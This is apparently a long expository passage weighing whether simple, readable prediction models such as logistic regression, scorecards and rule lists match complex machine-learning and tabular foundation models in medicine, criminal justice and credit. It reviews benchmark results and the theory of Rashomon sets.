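The foundation models' wins all came with 200 patients and a 3% event rate, or about six events. With so few events, logistic regression predicts risks that are much too extreme, and the foundation models' predictions were less so. TabICLv2's losses came at the same event rate with 3,000 patients. Much of its poor performance seems to come from one default setting that makes its predictions more extreme. At a 10% event rate and 3,000 patients, changing that setting raised the share of samples with acceptable calibration from 8–13% to 62–71%.

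The criterion for "equivalent" was loose. In 12 of the 48 scenarios, even a perfect model that predicted every patient's true risk counted only as equivalent to the regression. Models could also be equivalent without being good. With 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, the regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 met a basic standard of calibration in only 35% to 50% of samples. At the higher event rates, they met it in 63% to 83%.

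Ebrahim also drew 1,000 designs at random, with 4 to 30 inputs and 150 to 4,000 patients. The foundation models did better on these. By Ebrahim's estimates, each beat the regression by more than the margin in 25% to 38% of the designs and lost by that much in none. Most of the wins were in small samples with many inputs. The registered plan treats the random designs as the more general result, so the paper's title is somewhat more negative about foundation models than its evidence supports. Foundation models seem to give better-calibrated risk estimates when data are scarce, though they still need enough patients.

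In an exploratory part of the study, Ebrahim tested the models on data from real patients, and every model failed when the event rate changed. In a large stroke trial, 80% of the British patients were dead or dependent on others after six months, compared with 55% of patients elsewhere. Models built on the British patients greatly overestimated the risk in other countries. In a sepsis dataset, the event rate rose from 4.9% in one group to 19% in another, and every model's estimates were far too low.

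The remedy was the same for simple and complex models. Logistic recalibration takes a model's old predictions and fits two numbers, a and b, to local patients:

ln(new risk / (1 − new risk)) = a + b × ln(old risk / (1 − old risk))

For example, with a = −1.2 and b = 1, a predicted risk of 80% becomes 55%. Recalibration on 500 local patients reduced the average gap from at least 0.20 to between 0.014 and 0.023 in the stroke data, and from at least 0.12 to between 0.025 and 0.033 in the sepsis data. Recalibration on 100 patients helped less. A hospital that imports either kind of model therefore needs several hundred local outcomes.

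### Early warnings on hospital wards

Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate during their stay, and many hospitals use an early warning score to find them sooner. One such score, the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), is a scorecard of vital signs such as breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen level.

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared NEWS, its revision NEWS2, an older point score called MEWS and three commercial AI scores. It tested how well each predicted death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, using data from 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States. The table uses each score's high-risk alert level, set so that all had nearly the same rate of false alarms per reading. It omits NEWS2, which performed almost identically to NEWS.

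| Score | AUC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught, of 16,693 | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART (boosted trees) | 0.895 | 46,682 | 12,711 | 11 hours |
| NEWS (points) | 0.829 | 51,491 | 11,238 | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index (commercial AI) | 0.828 | 29,036 | 7,927 | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index (commercial AI) | 0.808 | 37,996 | 8,967 | 1 hour |
| MEWS (points) | 0.757 | 60,547 | 10,828 | 5 hours |

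eCART caught 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS and raised alerts in 4,809 fewer stays. At the lower alert level it caught practically the same number as NEWS but spared 41,540 stays an alert, although NEWS gave a longer warning, 31 hours compared with 22. About one eCART alert in six at that level was followed by deterioration within a day, compared with one in eleven for NEWS and one in sixteen for the Epic index. On a busy ward, where staff learn to ignore false alarms, that is a substantial gain.

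The Epic index was the most widely available of the AI scores, but it did worse than NEWS, the free point score. The "AI" label is therefore not a reliable guide to accuracy. This ranking is less certain than eCART's lead. Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that the Epic index appeared to outperform NEWS in two of three earlier academic studies, which defined deterioration differently. Staff could also see the Epic and Rothman scores during the study and may have acted on them, which could have changed the outcomes the scores were meant to predict.

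The authors' affiliations include AgileMD, which sells eCART. eCART's developers have since tested it at more hospitals. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, used 1.77 million past admissions to 21 hospitals that had supplied no training data. eCART had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.766 for NEWS. On 205,946 later admissions, for which eCART ran in real time, the AUCs were 0.828 and 0.767. All the AUCs are lower than in the 2024 study, mainly because the 2025 study counted every reading instead of one per stay, but eCART's lead over NEWS is about the same.

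An older version of eCART, built on logistic regression, scored 0.775 on the past admissions. In the largest of the three health systems, it scored slightly higher than the new version, 0.812 to 0.807, according to the results table. This seems to conflict with the paper's statement that the new version was best at every hospital. On the later admissions from the same system, the new version scored clearly higher, 0.817 to 0.774.

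eCART's lead doesn't show that a black box was necessary. Its 97 inputs include laboratory results and trends, and two of the most important are the highest breathing rate and the lowest blood pressure of the past 24 hours. None of the other scores in the 2024 study included those two. A readable additive model could use the same inputs, but neither study tried one. Nor are its boosted trees deep learning.

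Better prediction helps patients only if staff respond to the alerts, and few trials have tested that. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found only one trial randomising individual patients, which showed no significant effect on transfers to intensive care. NEJM Journal Watch describes a more encouraging trial that randomised 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions. The death rate was 0.55% in units that used a machine-learning score based on nurses' notes and 0.95% in the other units, a difference of one death per 250 patients.

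The Epic index, the weakest AI score in the 2024 comparison, may still be useful when it prompts action. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% at 11 hospitals that used the index to alert rapid-response teams. eCART's own evaluation at seven hospitals, *Multicenter Impact of a Real Time Early Warning System on Mortality*, compared the year before the score was introduced with the year after. The hospitals introduced new nursing routines and regular performance feedback at the same time, so the comparison cannot isolate the score's effect. None of these evaluations compared an AI score with NEWS using the same response team, which is the comparison a hospital would need to choose between them.

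### Which clinical tables favour the complex model

Hu and colleagues list the properties of a typical clinical table that favour regression: a few well-chosen inputs, a modest number of patients, noisy measurements and a yes-or-no outcome. The heart-attack survey has most of these properties but includes hundreds of thousands of respondents. Flexible models still captured almost nothing that an additive model had missed. A large sample is evidently not enough to give flexible models an advantage when each input affects the outcome mostly on its own.

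Complex models are more promising when patients are measured repeatedly. A patient's breathing rate may be normal now but have doubled since the morning, and its significance may depend on age and oxygen supply. *MultiCardioNet* (2026) describes an intensive-care study in which a neural network used four vital signs to predict deterioration ten hours ahead. Its AUC was 0.814, while logistic regression, random forests and two other methods scored between 0.762 and 0.781. Blood pressure and breathing rate are also part of the study's definition of deterioration, so the gap may be a different size for outcomes such as death. Deep learning has a stronger advantage with medical images and free text.

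Having many inputs is by itself a weaker reason to use a complex model than people often assume. Christodoulou and colleagues found 23 comparisons with more than 100 inputs, in which machine learning's median AUC was 0.005 lower than regression's. All 23 had a high risk of bias, so they cast doubt on the need for a complex model but don't settle the question.

Complex models also look better when they are compared with a fixed formula that nobody has fitted to the patients in question. FIB-4 estimates liver scarring from age, two liver enzymes and the platelet count. In *Machine-Learning-Enhanced Non-Invasive Testing for MASLD Fibrosis*, Angelakis, De Vito and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network with 354 weights on the same measurements from 486 Chinese patients. Its AUC was 0.77 in Malaysia and 0.67 in India, compared with 0.75 and 0.60 for FIB-4. TabPFN, which has 7.2 million weights,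 scored 0.69 and 0.66.

The two test groups had only 244 patients in total, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. An earlier logistic regression, fitted to routine blood markers from the same patients, had also outperformed FIB-4. Some of the gain may therefore come from fitting a model to patients with this disease, which doesn't require a neural network.

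## Do they match it in criminal justice, social policy and credit?

Short formulas predict reoffending about as well as the complex models researchers have compared them with, but both are wrong about a third of the time. In the best-known contest to predict life outcomes such as eviction, neither simple nor complex methods did well. In credit, however, a tabular foundation model ranked borrowers better than logistic regression on all 14 datasets in a 2026 benchmark, although it underestimated how many would default.

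### COMPAS, two variables and a crowd

COMPAS, the commercial score with the unpublished formula, has been used to assess more than a million defendants since 1998. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College compared its predictions with those of untrained people. They recruited 400 participants online and gave each one 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. The descriptions covered age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and the participants guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years.

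Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that participants' pooled answers correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend in 67% of 1,000 cases, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A model using only age and number of prior convictions was as accurate as COMPAS. Adding inputs barely helped. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports 66.6% accuracy for a logistic regression with seven. About 48% of the defendants reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 52% of the time.

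The company behind COMPAS, equivant, disputed the comparison. Dressel and Farid had described COMPAS as using 137 pieces of information. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant objected that most of these concern a defendant's needs and do not enter the risk score. It also complained that the researchers had no independent sample on which to check their results. Using fewer inputs makes COMPAS look simpler but doesn't make it more accurate. The lack of an independent sample is a limited concern for a model with two inputs, because such a model has little room to fit chance patterns.

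A better objection, from Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, is that the participants saw only facts that predict reoffending and learned after every answer whether they had been right. A judge has to pick those facts out of a thick file and rarely finds out what happened later. Several members of this team have spent their careers developing and studying risk scores, though none has ties to COMPAS. The team also notes that COMPAS beat the average individual, who was right 62% of the time; only the participants' pooled answers matched it.

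Lin, Jung and colleagues tested the objection with 645 new participants in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). Under the original conditions, they nearly reproduced the original result, with accuracy of 64% for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own logistic regression. On three other sets of outcomes, people did worse than the algorithms, especially without feedback.

Two of those datasets came from other states and included ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. Lin and colleagues ranked everyone by predicted risk and calculated what share of the people who later reoffended were in the riskier half. A random order would put 50% of them there. The LSI-R in the table is a checklist that many US courts and prisons use.

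| Dataset | People without feedback | LSI-R checklist | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midwestern state, 29% reoffended | 57% | 62% | 66% |
| Southwestern state, 9% returned to prison | 58% | 74% | 80% |

The regression used the same facts that the participants read, so a simple model can make much better use of a longer file than an untrained person does. The regression also outperformed the checklist here.

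### Three rules from CORELS

The secrecy of COMPAS led another team to ask whether a transparent model could do the same job. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best possible list of if-then rules. It minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

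The user chooses λ, the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point.

CORELS builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest total that any way of finishing the list could reach. If that is worse than the best complete list found so far, it discards the unfinished list and everything that could grow out of it. Once nothing is left to examine, the surviving list is provably the best that the candidate rules allow. On the Florida data this took under a minute, according to Rudin, who worked on CORELS. The result was:

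1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

In ten rounds of testing on held-out defendants, CORELS lists averaged 66.5% accuracy, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. Random forests did no better, and the comparison included no neural network.

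The list's age cutoffs produce some odd results. A 20-year-old man with no prior offences gets a "yes", but would get a "no" once he turned 21. A 22-year-old defendant with three prior offences gets a "yes", but a 24-year-old with the same record gets a "no". A judge or defence lawyer can see these jumps at once and argue about them, which nobody can do with COMPAS.

The proof of optimality also covers only the training data and lists of this kind, so another list could do better on new defendants. Angelino and colleagues warn that CORELS gives every mistake the same weight, so detaining a harmless person counts the same as releasing a dangerous one.

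### Beyond one Florida county

The Florida data are a weak basis for general conclusions. They come from one county and contain few facts about each person. Age and prior record carry most of the information, so a complex model has hardly any chance to show an advantage. The outcome recorded is a new arrest, which depends on the police as well as on the defendant. Dressel and Farid noted that Black people are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences.

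*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) used richer records from Broward County and the state of Kentucky, and counted only new charges that ended in a conviction. It covered six types of reoffending, including violent, drug and property crime, each predicted over six months and over two years, for a total of 12 problems. Black boxes were not significantly better than readable models on any of them. The readable models included explainable boosting machines and scorecards from RiskSLIM, the algorithm behind 2HELPS2B. These models generally beat both COMPAS and the Arnold Public Safety Assessment, a published point score that several states use before trial.

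But models built in one place did worse in the other, so Wang and colleagues advise each jurisdiction to fit its own model and refit it over time. This matters because jurisdictions often buy COMPAS and similar products and adjust them only slightly for local use. In Kentucky, two of the readable models were roughly calibrated for Black and white defendants and for men and women, while the Arnold score was poorly calibrated at high scores.

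Newer algorithms have not improved accuracy much. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) describes small decision trees that classify the riskiest cases within the first few questions. These trees misclassified 33.1% of the COMPAS test cases, close to the 33.5% for CORELS nine years earlier, and 30.5% of cases in another reoffending dataset. The small change on COMPAS suggests that the records, rather than the algorithms, limit accuracy.

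Rudin, the best-known advocate of readable models, is an author of all three of these papers on them, so a sceptic might want evidence from other researchers. The logistic regressions of Dressel and Farid and of Lin and colleagues provide some, and their results support the same conclusion.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported the results of a contest to predict six life outcomes: eviction, material hardship, a parent's layoff, a parent's participation in job training, and a child's school grades and perseverance. The data came from a study that had followed more than 4,000 US families since a child's birth. Contestants received almost 13,000 columns of data from birth to age 9, along with the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, and had to predict the outcomes for the rest.

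The organisers scored each entry on families whose outcomes the contestants had never seen:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the outcome for family i, ŷᵢ is the predicted outcome and ȳ is the average outcome among the training families. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting that average for every family scores 0.

Among the 160 teams with valid entries, the best R² was about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 cuts the typical error by only about 11% compared with predicting the average for everyone, and an R² of 0.05 cuts it by 2.5%. The organisers' benchmark was a regression with four inputs: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The best entries were only slightly better than this benchmark, and their predictions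 were closer to one another than to the families' actual outcomes.

The contest has a weakness as a test of complex methods, because it had only about 2,000 training families for 13,000 columns. More families might have helped. In a 2024 study, Ian Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to look for other causes of error. They concluded that some of the error came from having too little training data, and some from events and relationships that the survey had missed or that nobody could have measured in advance. A better algorithm can reduce only the first kind of error. Lundberg and his colleagues expect many life outcomes to remain hard to predict even with large datasets.

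### Where the complex model wins: credit

Lenders have far more data about far more people, and a default is a clearer outcome than a child's perseverance. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets of 1,225 to 307,511 rows. The four best were all tabular foundation models. The table shows two of them beside the best boosted trees and logistic regression. The rows for 750 loans and for the two default rates come from experiments that shrank large datasets or removed defaults from them.

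| | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC, all 14 datasets | 0.764 | 0.760 | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| AUC with 750 loans (9 datasets) | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| AUC at a 15% default rate (6 datasets) | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| AUC at a 0.25% default rate (6 datasets) | 0.718 | 0.715 | 0.683 | 0.689 |
| Actual minus predicted default rate, in percentage points | +1.42 | +0.68 | −1.27 | +0.08 |

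TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on every dataset, by an average of 0.050, a much larger difference than in the heart-attack survey. It also beat CatBoost on 13 datasets, but by an average of only 0.015. The exception was the largest dataset, which is consistent with BeyondArena, where foundation models had trouble with very large tables.

Baesens and colleagues stress that foundation models are strongest when data are scarce. This holds against CatBoost, but their lead over logistic regression shrinks, to 0.027 with 750 loans. When the team cut the default rate from 15% to 0.25%, that lead fell from 0.067 to 0.029 because logistic regression lost less accuracy than the other models. At the lowest rate, logistic regression overtook CatBoost. These small samples and rare defaults are artificial, so a real portfolio of 750 specialised loans may behave differently.

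The benchmark shows that logistic regression is the wrong choice for many lenders who want the best ranking, but not that they need a black box, because its 33 methods included no additive model and no scorecard. Lenders' scorecards usually avoid the constant slopes of plain logistic regression by cutting income or age into bands and giving each band its own points. One of the 14 datasets, on Taiwanese credit cards, is also in TabArena, where the explainable boosting machine closed nearly all of the gap between the linear model and a blended neural network. The benchmark doesn't show whether that would happen on the other 13 datasets.

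Two features of the design may also make the foundation models look better than they are. On tables with more than 99 columns, the team replaced the columns with at most 99 mixtures of them, and Grinsztajn and colleagues had found that mixing columns makes tree-based models perform worse. The team also ignored time when splitting the loans into training and test data, whereas a lender always makes predictions about future borrowers.

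The simple model has a larger disadvantage in predicting what share of a loan the lender will lose if the borrower defaults. On seven datasets, linear regression had a mean R² of 0.343, compared with 0.487 for CatBoost and 0.537 for TabPFN-3.

Logistic regression estimated the overall level of risk better than TabPFN-3, which predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets. TabPFN-3's predictions were too low by an average of 1.42 percentage points, or 142 unexpected defaults in every 10,000 loans. Logistic regression was nearly unbiased on average, although errors in opposite directions on different datasets can cancel out in that average. Underpredicting defaults may not matter to a lender that only ranks applicants, but it should matter a great deal to a bank that uses the predictions to decide how much capital to hold.

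Despite the bias, TabPFN-3's individual probabilities were more accurate overall than logistic regression's, with a mean squared error of 0.125 compared with 0.144. Banks routinely adjust a model's output to the default rate they observe, and the recalibration formula from the stroke and sepsis data could make this adjustment here. The adjustment needs enough past defaults to be reliable, which portfolios with rare defaults don't have.

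### Equal accuracy and equal uselessness

A simple model and a complex one can be equally accurate because neither is useful. Lin and colleagues give an example from Broward County, where COMPAS and logistic regression were both right 89% of the time about who would face a new arrest for a violent crime. Only 11% of defendants did, so predicting that nobody would is also right 89% of the time. As yes-or-no forecasts, neither model improved on that prediction, and choosing the readable one would not have helped. Any comparison of two models therefore needs to include a baseline that makes the same prediction for everyone.

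A model that fails as a forecast can still be useful for ranking people by risk. In the southwestern data, logistic regression put 80% of the people who returned to prison in the riskier half. But only 9% of everyone returned, so even in the riskier half only about 14% did. A probation service could reasonably use such a ranking to decide whom to offer drug treatment first, but it would be a poor reason to imprison anyone.

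In 2023 Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan went further and argued against a whole class of such uses, which they call predictive optimization. In these systems, an institution uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision about that person on the prediction. They examined eight consequential applications and concluded that all of them share flaws that redesign does not easily remove. Social outcomes are hard to predict, as the Fragile Families Challenge showed. The data record something other than what the institution cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes. The people in the training data differ from those the system is used on.

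Their most basic objection is that even an accurate prediction need not lead to a good decision. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a defendant will miss her court date, and the reason is that she has no car. The prediction doesn't show whether the court should jail her, text her a reminder or give her a bus ticket. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017), in *Interventions over Predictions*, had already urged a similar shift in criminal justice, from forecasting crime to finding out what would prevent it. Most of these objections apply as much to a three-rule list as to a deep network. A readable model helps mainly with one other objection, that people cannot effectively contest the decision. The four critics conclude that developers should have to show that such a system does no harm before anyone uses it.

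Wang and colleagues, who built the Kentucky models, argue against an earlier call to abolish risk scores. Without a score, they say, judges rely on intuition, which decades of studies have found less reliable than statistics. Judges also look at the same arrest records, so any racial distortion in those records remains. The legal scholar Mayson agrees that human prediction carries the same inequality, but concludes that if the state cannot measure a risk without racial distortion, that risk cannot justify coercion, whether a person or a model makes the prediction.

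The reply is convincing where an official has to make a forecast anyway, as US judges often do when deciding bail. In those cases, a short, published, locally fitted formula is probably better than unaided judgment, although Lin and colleagues tested lay people, not judges. The reply is much less convincing where the institution doesn't need a forecast. For example, a city that wants to prevent evictions could offer help to every family that falls behind on rent, without predicting which ones would lose their homes.

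## Why can a simple model be as accurate as a complex one?

When much of an outcome is due to chance, no model can predict it well, and a short rule can come close to the best accuracy possible. Rudin and colleagues base a mathematical argument on this. Their argument fits much of the evidence from medicine and criminal justice, but some of its conditions are hard to check. It also doesn't rule out the gains that neural networks made on noisy tabular data in 2026.

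### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's reply

Breiman (2001) graded two methods he had helped to invent. Single decision trees got an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Random forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He called this conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma, and advised people to pursue accuracy first and try to understand the model afterwards. His evidence included these error rates on new cases:

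| Task | Single tree (CART) | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Type of glass | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |

The forest made 73% fewer errors than the tree on letters but only 4% fewer on diabetes. Rudin attributes such differences to noise. A task is noisy if two cases with the same inputs can have different outcomes, as when only one of two similar patients falls ill. It is noise-free if the inputs determine the answer, as a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin expects complex models to be more accurate than simple ones only on noise-free tasks.

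Rudin also thinks Breiman's idea of a simple model was too narrow, because it included plain linear models and CART trees but not additive models or trees optimised as a whole. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, raised a similar objection in 2001. His scorecards with 27 to 36 inputs all did equally well on test data, and slightly better than a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Rudin considers this result the norm, although Breiman called it an exception.

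A high error rate doesn't prove that a task is noisy, because errors can also come from missing inputs or a poor model. On the glass data, the single tree was wrong 30% of the time, yet the forest did much better.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose 1,000 people leave prison, and only their age and criminal record help predict whether they will reoffend. The best possible model uses the true risk for each combination of age and record, and predicts "yes" wherever that risk is above 50%. A coarse rule ignores age and predicts "yes" for everyone with many prior offences.

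| Group | People | True risk | Correct, best model | Correct, coarse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, many offences | 200 | 70% | 140 | 140 |
| Older, many offences | 200 | 45% | 110 | 90 |
| Younger, few offences | 300 | 40% | 180 | 180 |
| Older, few offences | 300 | 25% | 225 | 225 |
| *Total* | *1,000* | *42.5%* | *655* | *635* |

No model can be right more than 65.5% of the time, however complex it is. The coarse rule is right 63.5% of the time, and predicting that nobody will reoffend is right 57.5% of the time. The rule makes the wrong choice for a fifth of the people, but this costs only two percentage points because their risk is close to 50%:

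accuracy lost = share of people × |1 − 2 × risk| = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

If chance played no part, so that everyone in the first group reoffended and nobody else did, the best model would always be right. The coarse rule would be wrong about all 200 older people with many offences, so its accuracy would be 20 points lower than the best model's instead of two.

However, a simple rule can be nearly as accurate as the best model at yes-or-no forecasts and still be clearly worse at ranking people. In the noisy example, the best model's AUC is 0.671 and the coarse rule's is 0.623, because the rule cannot rank people within its two large groups. If the rule also used age, the gap would close entirely, and the result would still be a tree with only four endpoints.

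### From many good models to a simple one

Breiman also observed that a dataset often has many different models with almost the same error. For instance, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 inputs for a linear regression, and many of the resulting models usually come within 1% of the lowest error. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same crime.

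The Rashomon set makes the idea precise. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L(f) be the loss of model f on the training data, such as its error rate, and let f* be the model with the lowest loss. Then:

Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set / size of F

If the best tree is wrong 30% of the time and ε is 0.01, the set contains every tree that is wrong at most 31% of the time.

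Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, argue that a large Rashomon set probably contains a simple model. They first consider an artificial case where the simple models are a random sample of the complex class. If the Rashomon ratio, the fraction of the complex class that is in the set, is r, the chance that n simple models all fall outside the set is about (1 − r)ⁿ. With a ratio of 1% and 526 simple models, that chance is about 0.5%.

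Real simple models are not a random sample, so a further theorem relies on two other conditions:

1. Every good complex model has a simple model close to it, meaning that their predictions differ by at most a small amount δ.
2. The loss changes smoothly, so that two models whose predictions differ by δ have losses that differ by at most K × δ, for some fixed number K.

Suppose the best complex model has a loss of 0.30, ε is 0.02, K is 1 and δ is 0.01. The simple model next to it has a loss of at most 0.31, which is below the limit of 0.32, so it belongs to the set. A larger set can contain more good complex models that lie far apart. Each has its own simple neighbour, so the set contains more simple models too.

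The argument depends mostly on the first condition, which can easily fail. With one input, the condition is easy to meet, since a staircase with ten steps can follow any steadily rising curve from 0 to 1 to within 0.05. With many inputs, it is much harder to meet. If a model divides the inputs into a fixed grid of cells and makes one prediction per cell, halving the guaranteed error takes 2ᵈ times as many cells for d inputs. For ten inputs, that is 1,024 times as many cells, and a model of that size is no longer simple. The condition is more plausible when each input acts mostly on its own, because an additive model then needs only one curve per input.

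Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify, so they looked for indirect evidence in 38 datasets. They estimated each dataset's Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees of depth seven, then compared five methods ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees. In every dataset with a large ratio, the methods' accuracies were within about five percentage points of one another.

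But the "large" share of good trees was only about 10⁻³⁷ percent. A random sample of trees would practically never include a good one, so the argument depends on simple models being well spread through the class rather than on good models being common. Five points is also a loose standard, since many gaps between simple and complex models in published benchmarks are smaller.

The experiment suggests that if several standard methods perform about equally well on a tabular dataset, it is worth looking for a simple model. This test is easy to run but not conclusive, because the methods also performed alike on some datasets with small ratios.

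### How noise enlarges the set

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in four steps why so many tabular datasets about people have large Rashomon sets.

First, noise makes a model's errors more variable. A model that is wrong 10% of the time has an error variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Randomly flipping 20% of the recorded outcomes raises the same model's error rate to 26% and its error variance to 0.19.

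Second, higher variance makes training error a less reliable guide to error on new cases. The part of the possible gap between the two errors that depends on noise grows with √(variance / n), where n is the number of training cases.

Third, the analyst sees this gap on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models. To imitate this, the team flipped outcomes in four real datasets and chose the depth of CART trees by cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on held-out parts of the data. The more outcomes they flipped, the shallower the best tree became.

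Fourth, simpler classes have larger Rashomon ratios, because the number of bad models grows faster with complexity than the number of good ones. The team measured this on 19 datasets. They also proved it for decision trees, assuming that every endpoint of a good tree is right clearly more often than wrong, and that some inputs are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves.

Noise can also enlarge the set without any change of class. If two models are wrong 10% and 14% of the time, flipping 20% of the outcomes at random makes them wrong 26% and 28.4% of the time, which shrinks the gap from 4 points to 2.4. If ε is 3 points, the second model now belongs to the set. In experiments with 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average as the team flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes.

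Semenova and colleagues say that the link between noise and larger sets rests mainly on experiments rather than tight mathematical bounds. The link also depends on how much data there is. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, a 2024 paper, argues that noise forces the user to simplify even if a complex process produced the data. But the square-root formula implies that about twice as many cases would offset the rise in variance from 0.09 to 0.19, so a lender with 300,000 loans has less reason to simplify than a hospital with 500 patients.

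### Most of the gain comes first

David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, reached a similar conclusion without using Rashomon sets. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), he argues that the first simple model achieves most of the achievable predictive accuracy, so later refinements can add little.

One reason is that inputs overlap. Suppose each input has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, so each alone explains 25% of the outcome's variation. Two uncorrelated inputs together explain 50%. If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, the second adds only 1.3 percentage points to the first.

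On ten randomly chosen datasets, Hand compared the best published result with linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s, and with a baseline that always predicts the most common class. Linear discriminant analysis achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over the baseline. On a diabetes dataset, the baseline was wrong 35.0% of the time, linear discriminant analysis 22.1% and the best method 19.8%.

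The remaining gain may also disappear in use. Hand built a linear model and a decision tree from data on 5,000 customers of a British bank and applied both to later borrowers. The tree was better at first, but its lead had faded by about the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so by the time the bank knew how the first 5,000 had turned out and could build the models, it would already have reached roughly that customer. This is one bank in the 1990s, but the same delay affects anyone who predicts a distant outcome.

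Hand's measure is misleading when errors are rare. On one dataset, the linear method achieved 91% of the possible improvement, but it was wrong 8.3% of the time, while the best method was wrong only 1.4% of the time. If each error could injure someone, the linear method would be about six times as dangerous. The statistician Jerome Friedman replied that hype about new methods does not rule out important progress, and gave reading zip codes as an example. In *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand accepted that there had been substantial advances and that the ratio of error rates might be the right measure for that task. This agrees with Rudin's distinction, because zip codes are nearly noise-free.

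### Searching for the best small tree

Even if a good simple model exists, someone has to find it, and CART often can't. Newer programs score trees much as CORELS scores rule lists, with a penalty γ for each endpoint. They search for the tree with the lowest total of

number of errors + γ × number of endpoints

Checking every tree is hopeless. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ trees of depth four.

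Each question in a tree splits the data into two smaller problems, which exact programs can solve separately. They store each result to reuse if the same subset of cases comes up again and, like CORELS, discard branches of the search that provably contain no solution. This can find the best tree or the entire Rashomon set, but the time and memory needed can grow exponentially with the number of inputs and the depth of the tree.

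*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAXIS, an algorithm that finds nearly the whole set much faster by estimating how good each branch can become. Suppose the best tree has a total of 100 and the user wants every tree with a total up to 103. For each possible first question, a quick method completes the tree on both sides. If the left and right sides have totals of 60 and 45, the tree's total is 105 and PRAXIS drops the question. If the totals are 55 and 46, it keeps the question and searches the left side for subtrees with totals up to 57, which is 103 minus 46. If it later finds a right side with a total of 45, it raises the left side's limit to 58 and searches again.

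The shortcut can discard good trees. In the first case, a better completion might have scored 102. Heile and colleagues therefore checked PRAXIS against exact programs on 22 datasets. On each dataset, it recovered more than 98% of the set on average. When they asked for all trees within 3% of the best, the first tree on the list matched the exact optimum on every dataset where both programs finished.

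On a dataset of customer departures with 472 yes-or-no inputs, PRAXIS took 35 seconds and the fastest exact program took 34 hours. On a dataset with 11 million rows, PRAXIS took 40 minutes, while no other program finished within 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory.

With the whole set, people can choose a tree for reasons that are hard to write into a formula. A hospital could reject every tree that needs an expensive test, or one that uses blood pressure in a way its doctors find implausible. Babbar and colleagues do something similar by searching for all the near-optimal trees that classify the riskiest cases first.

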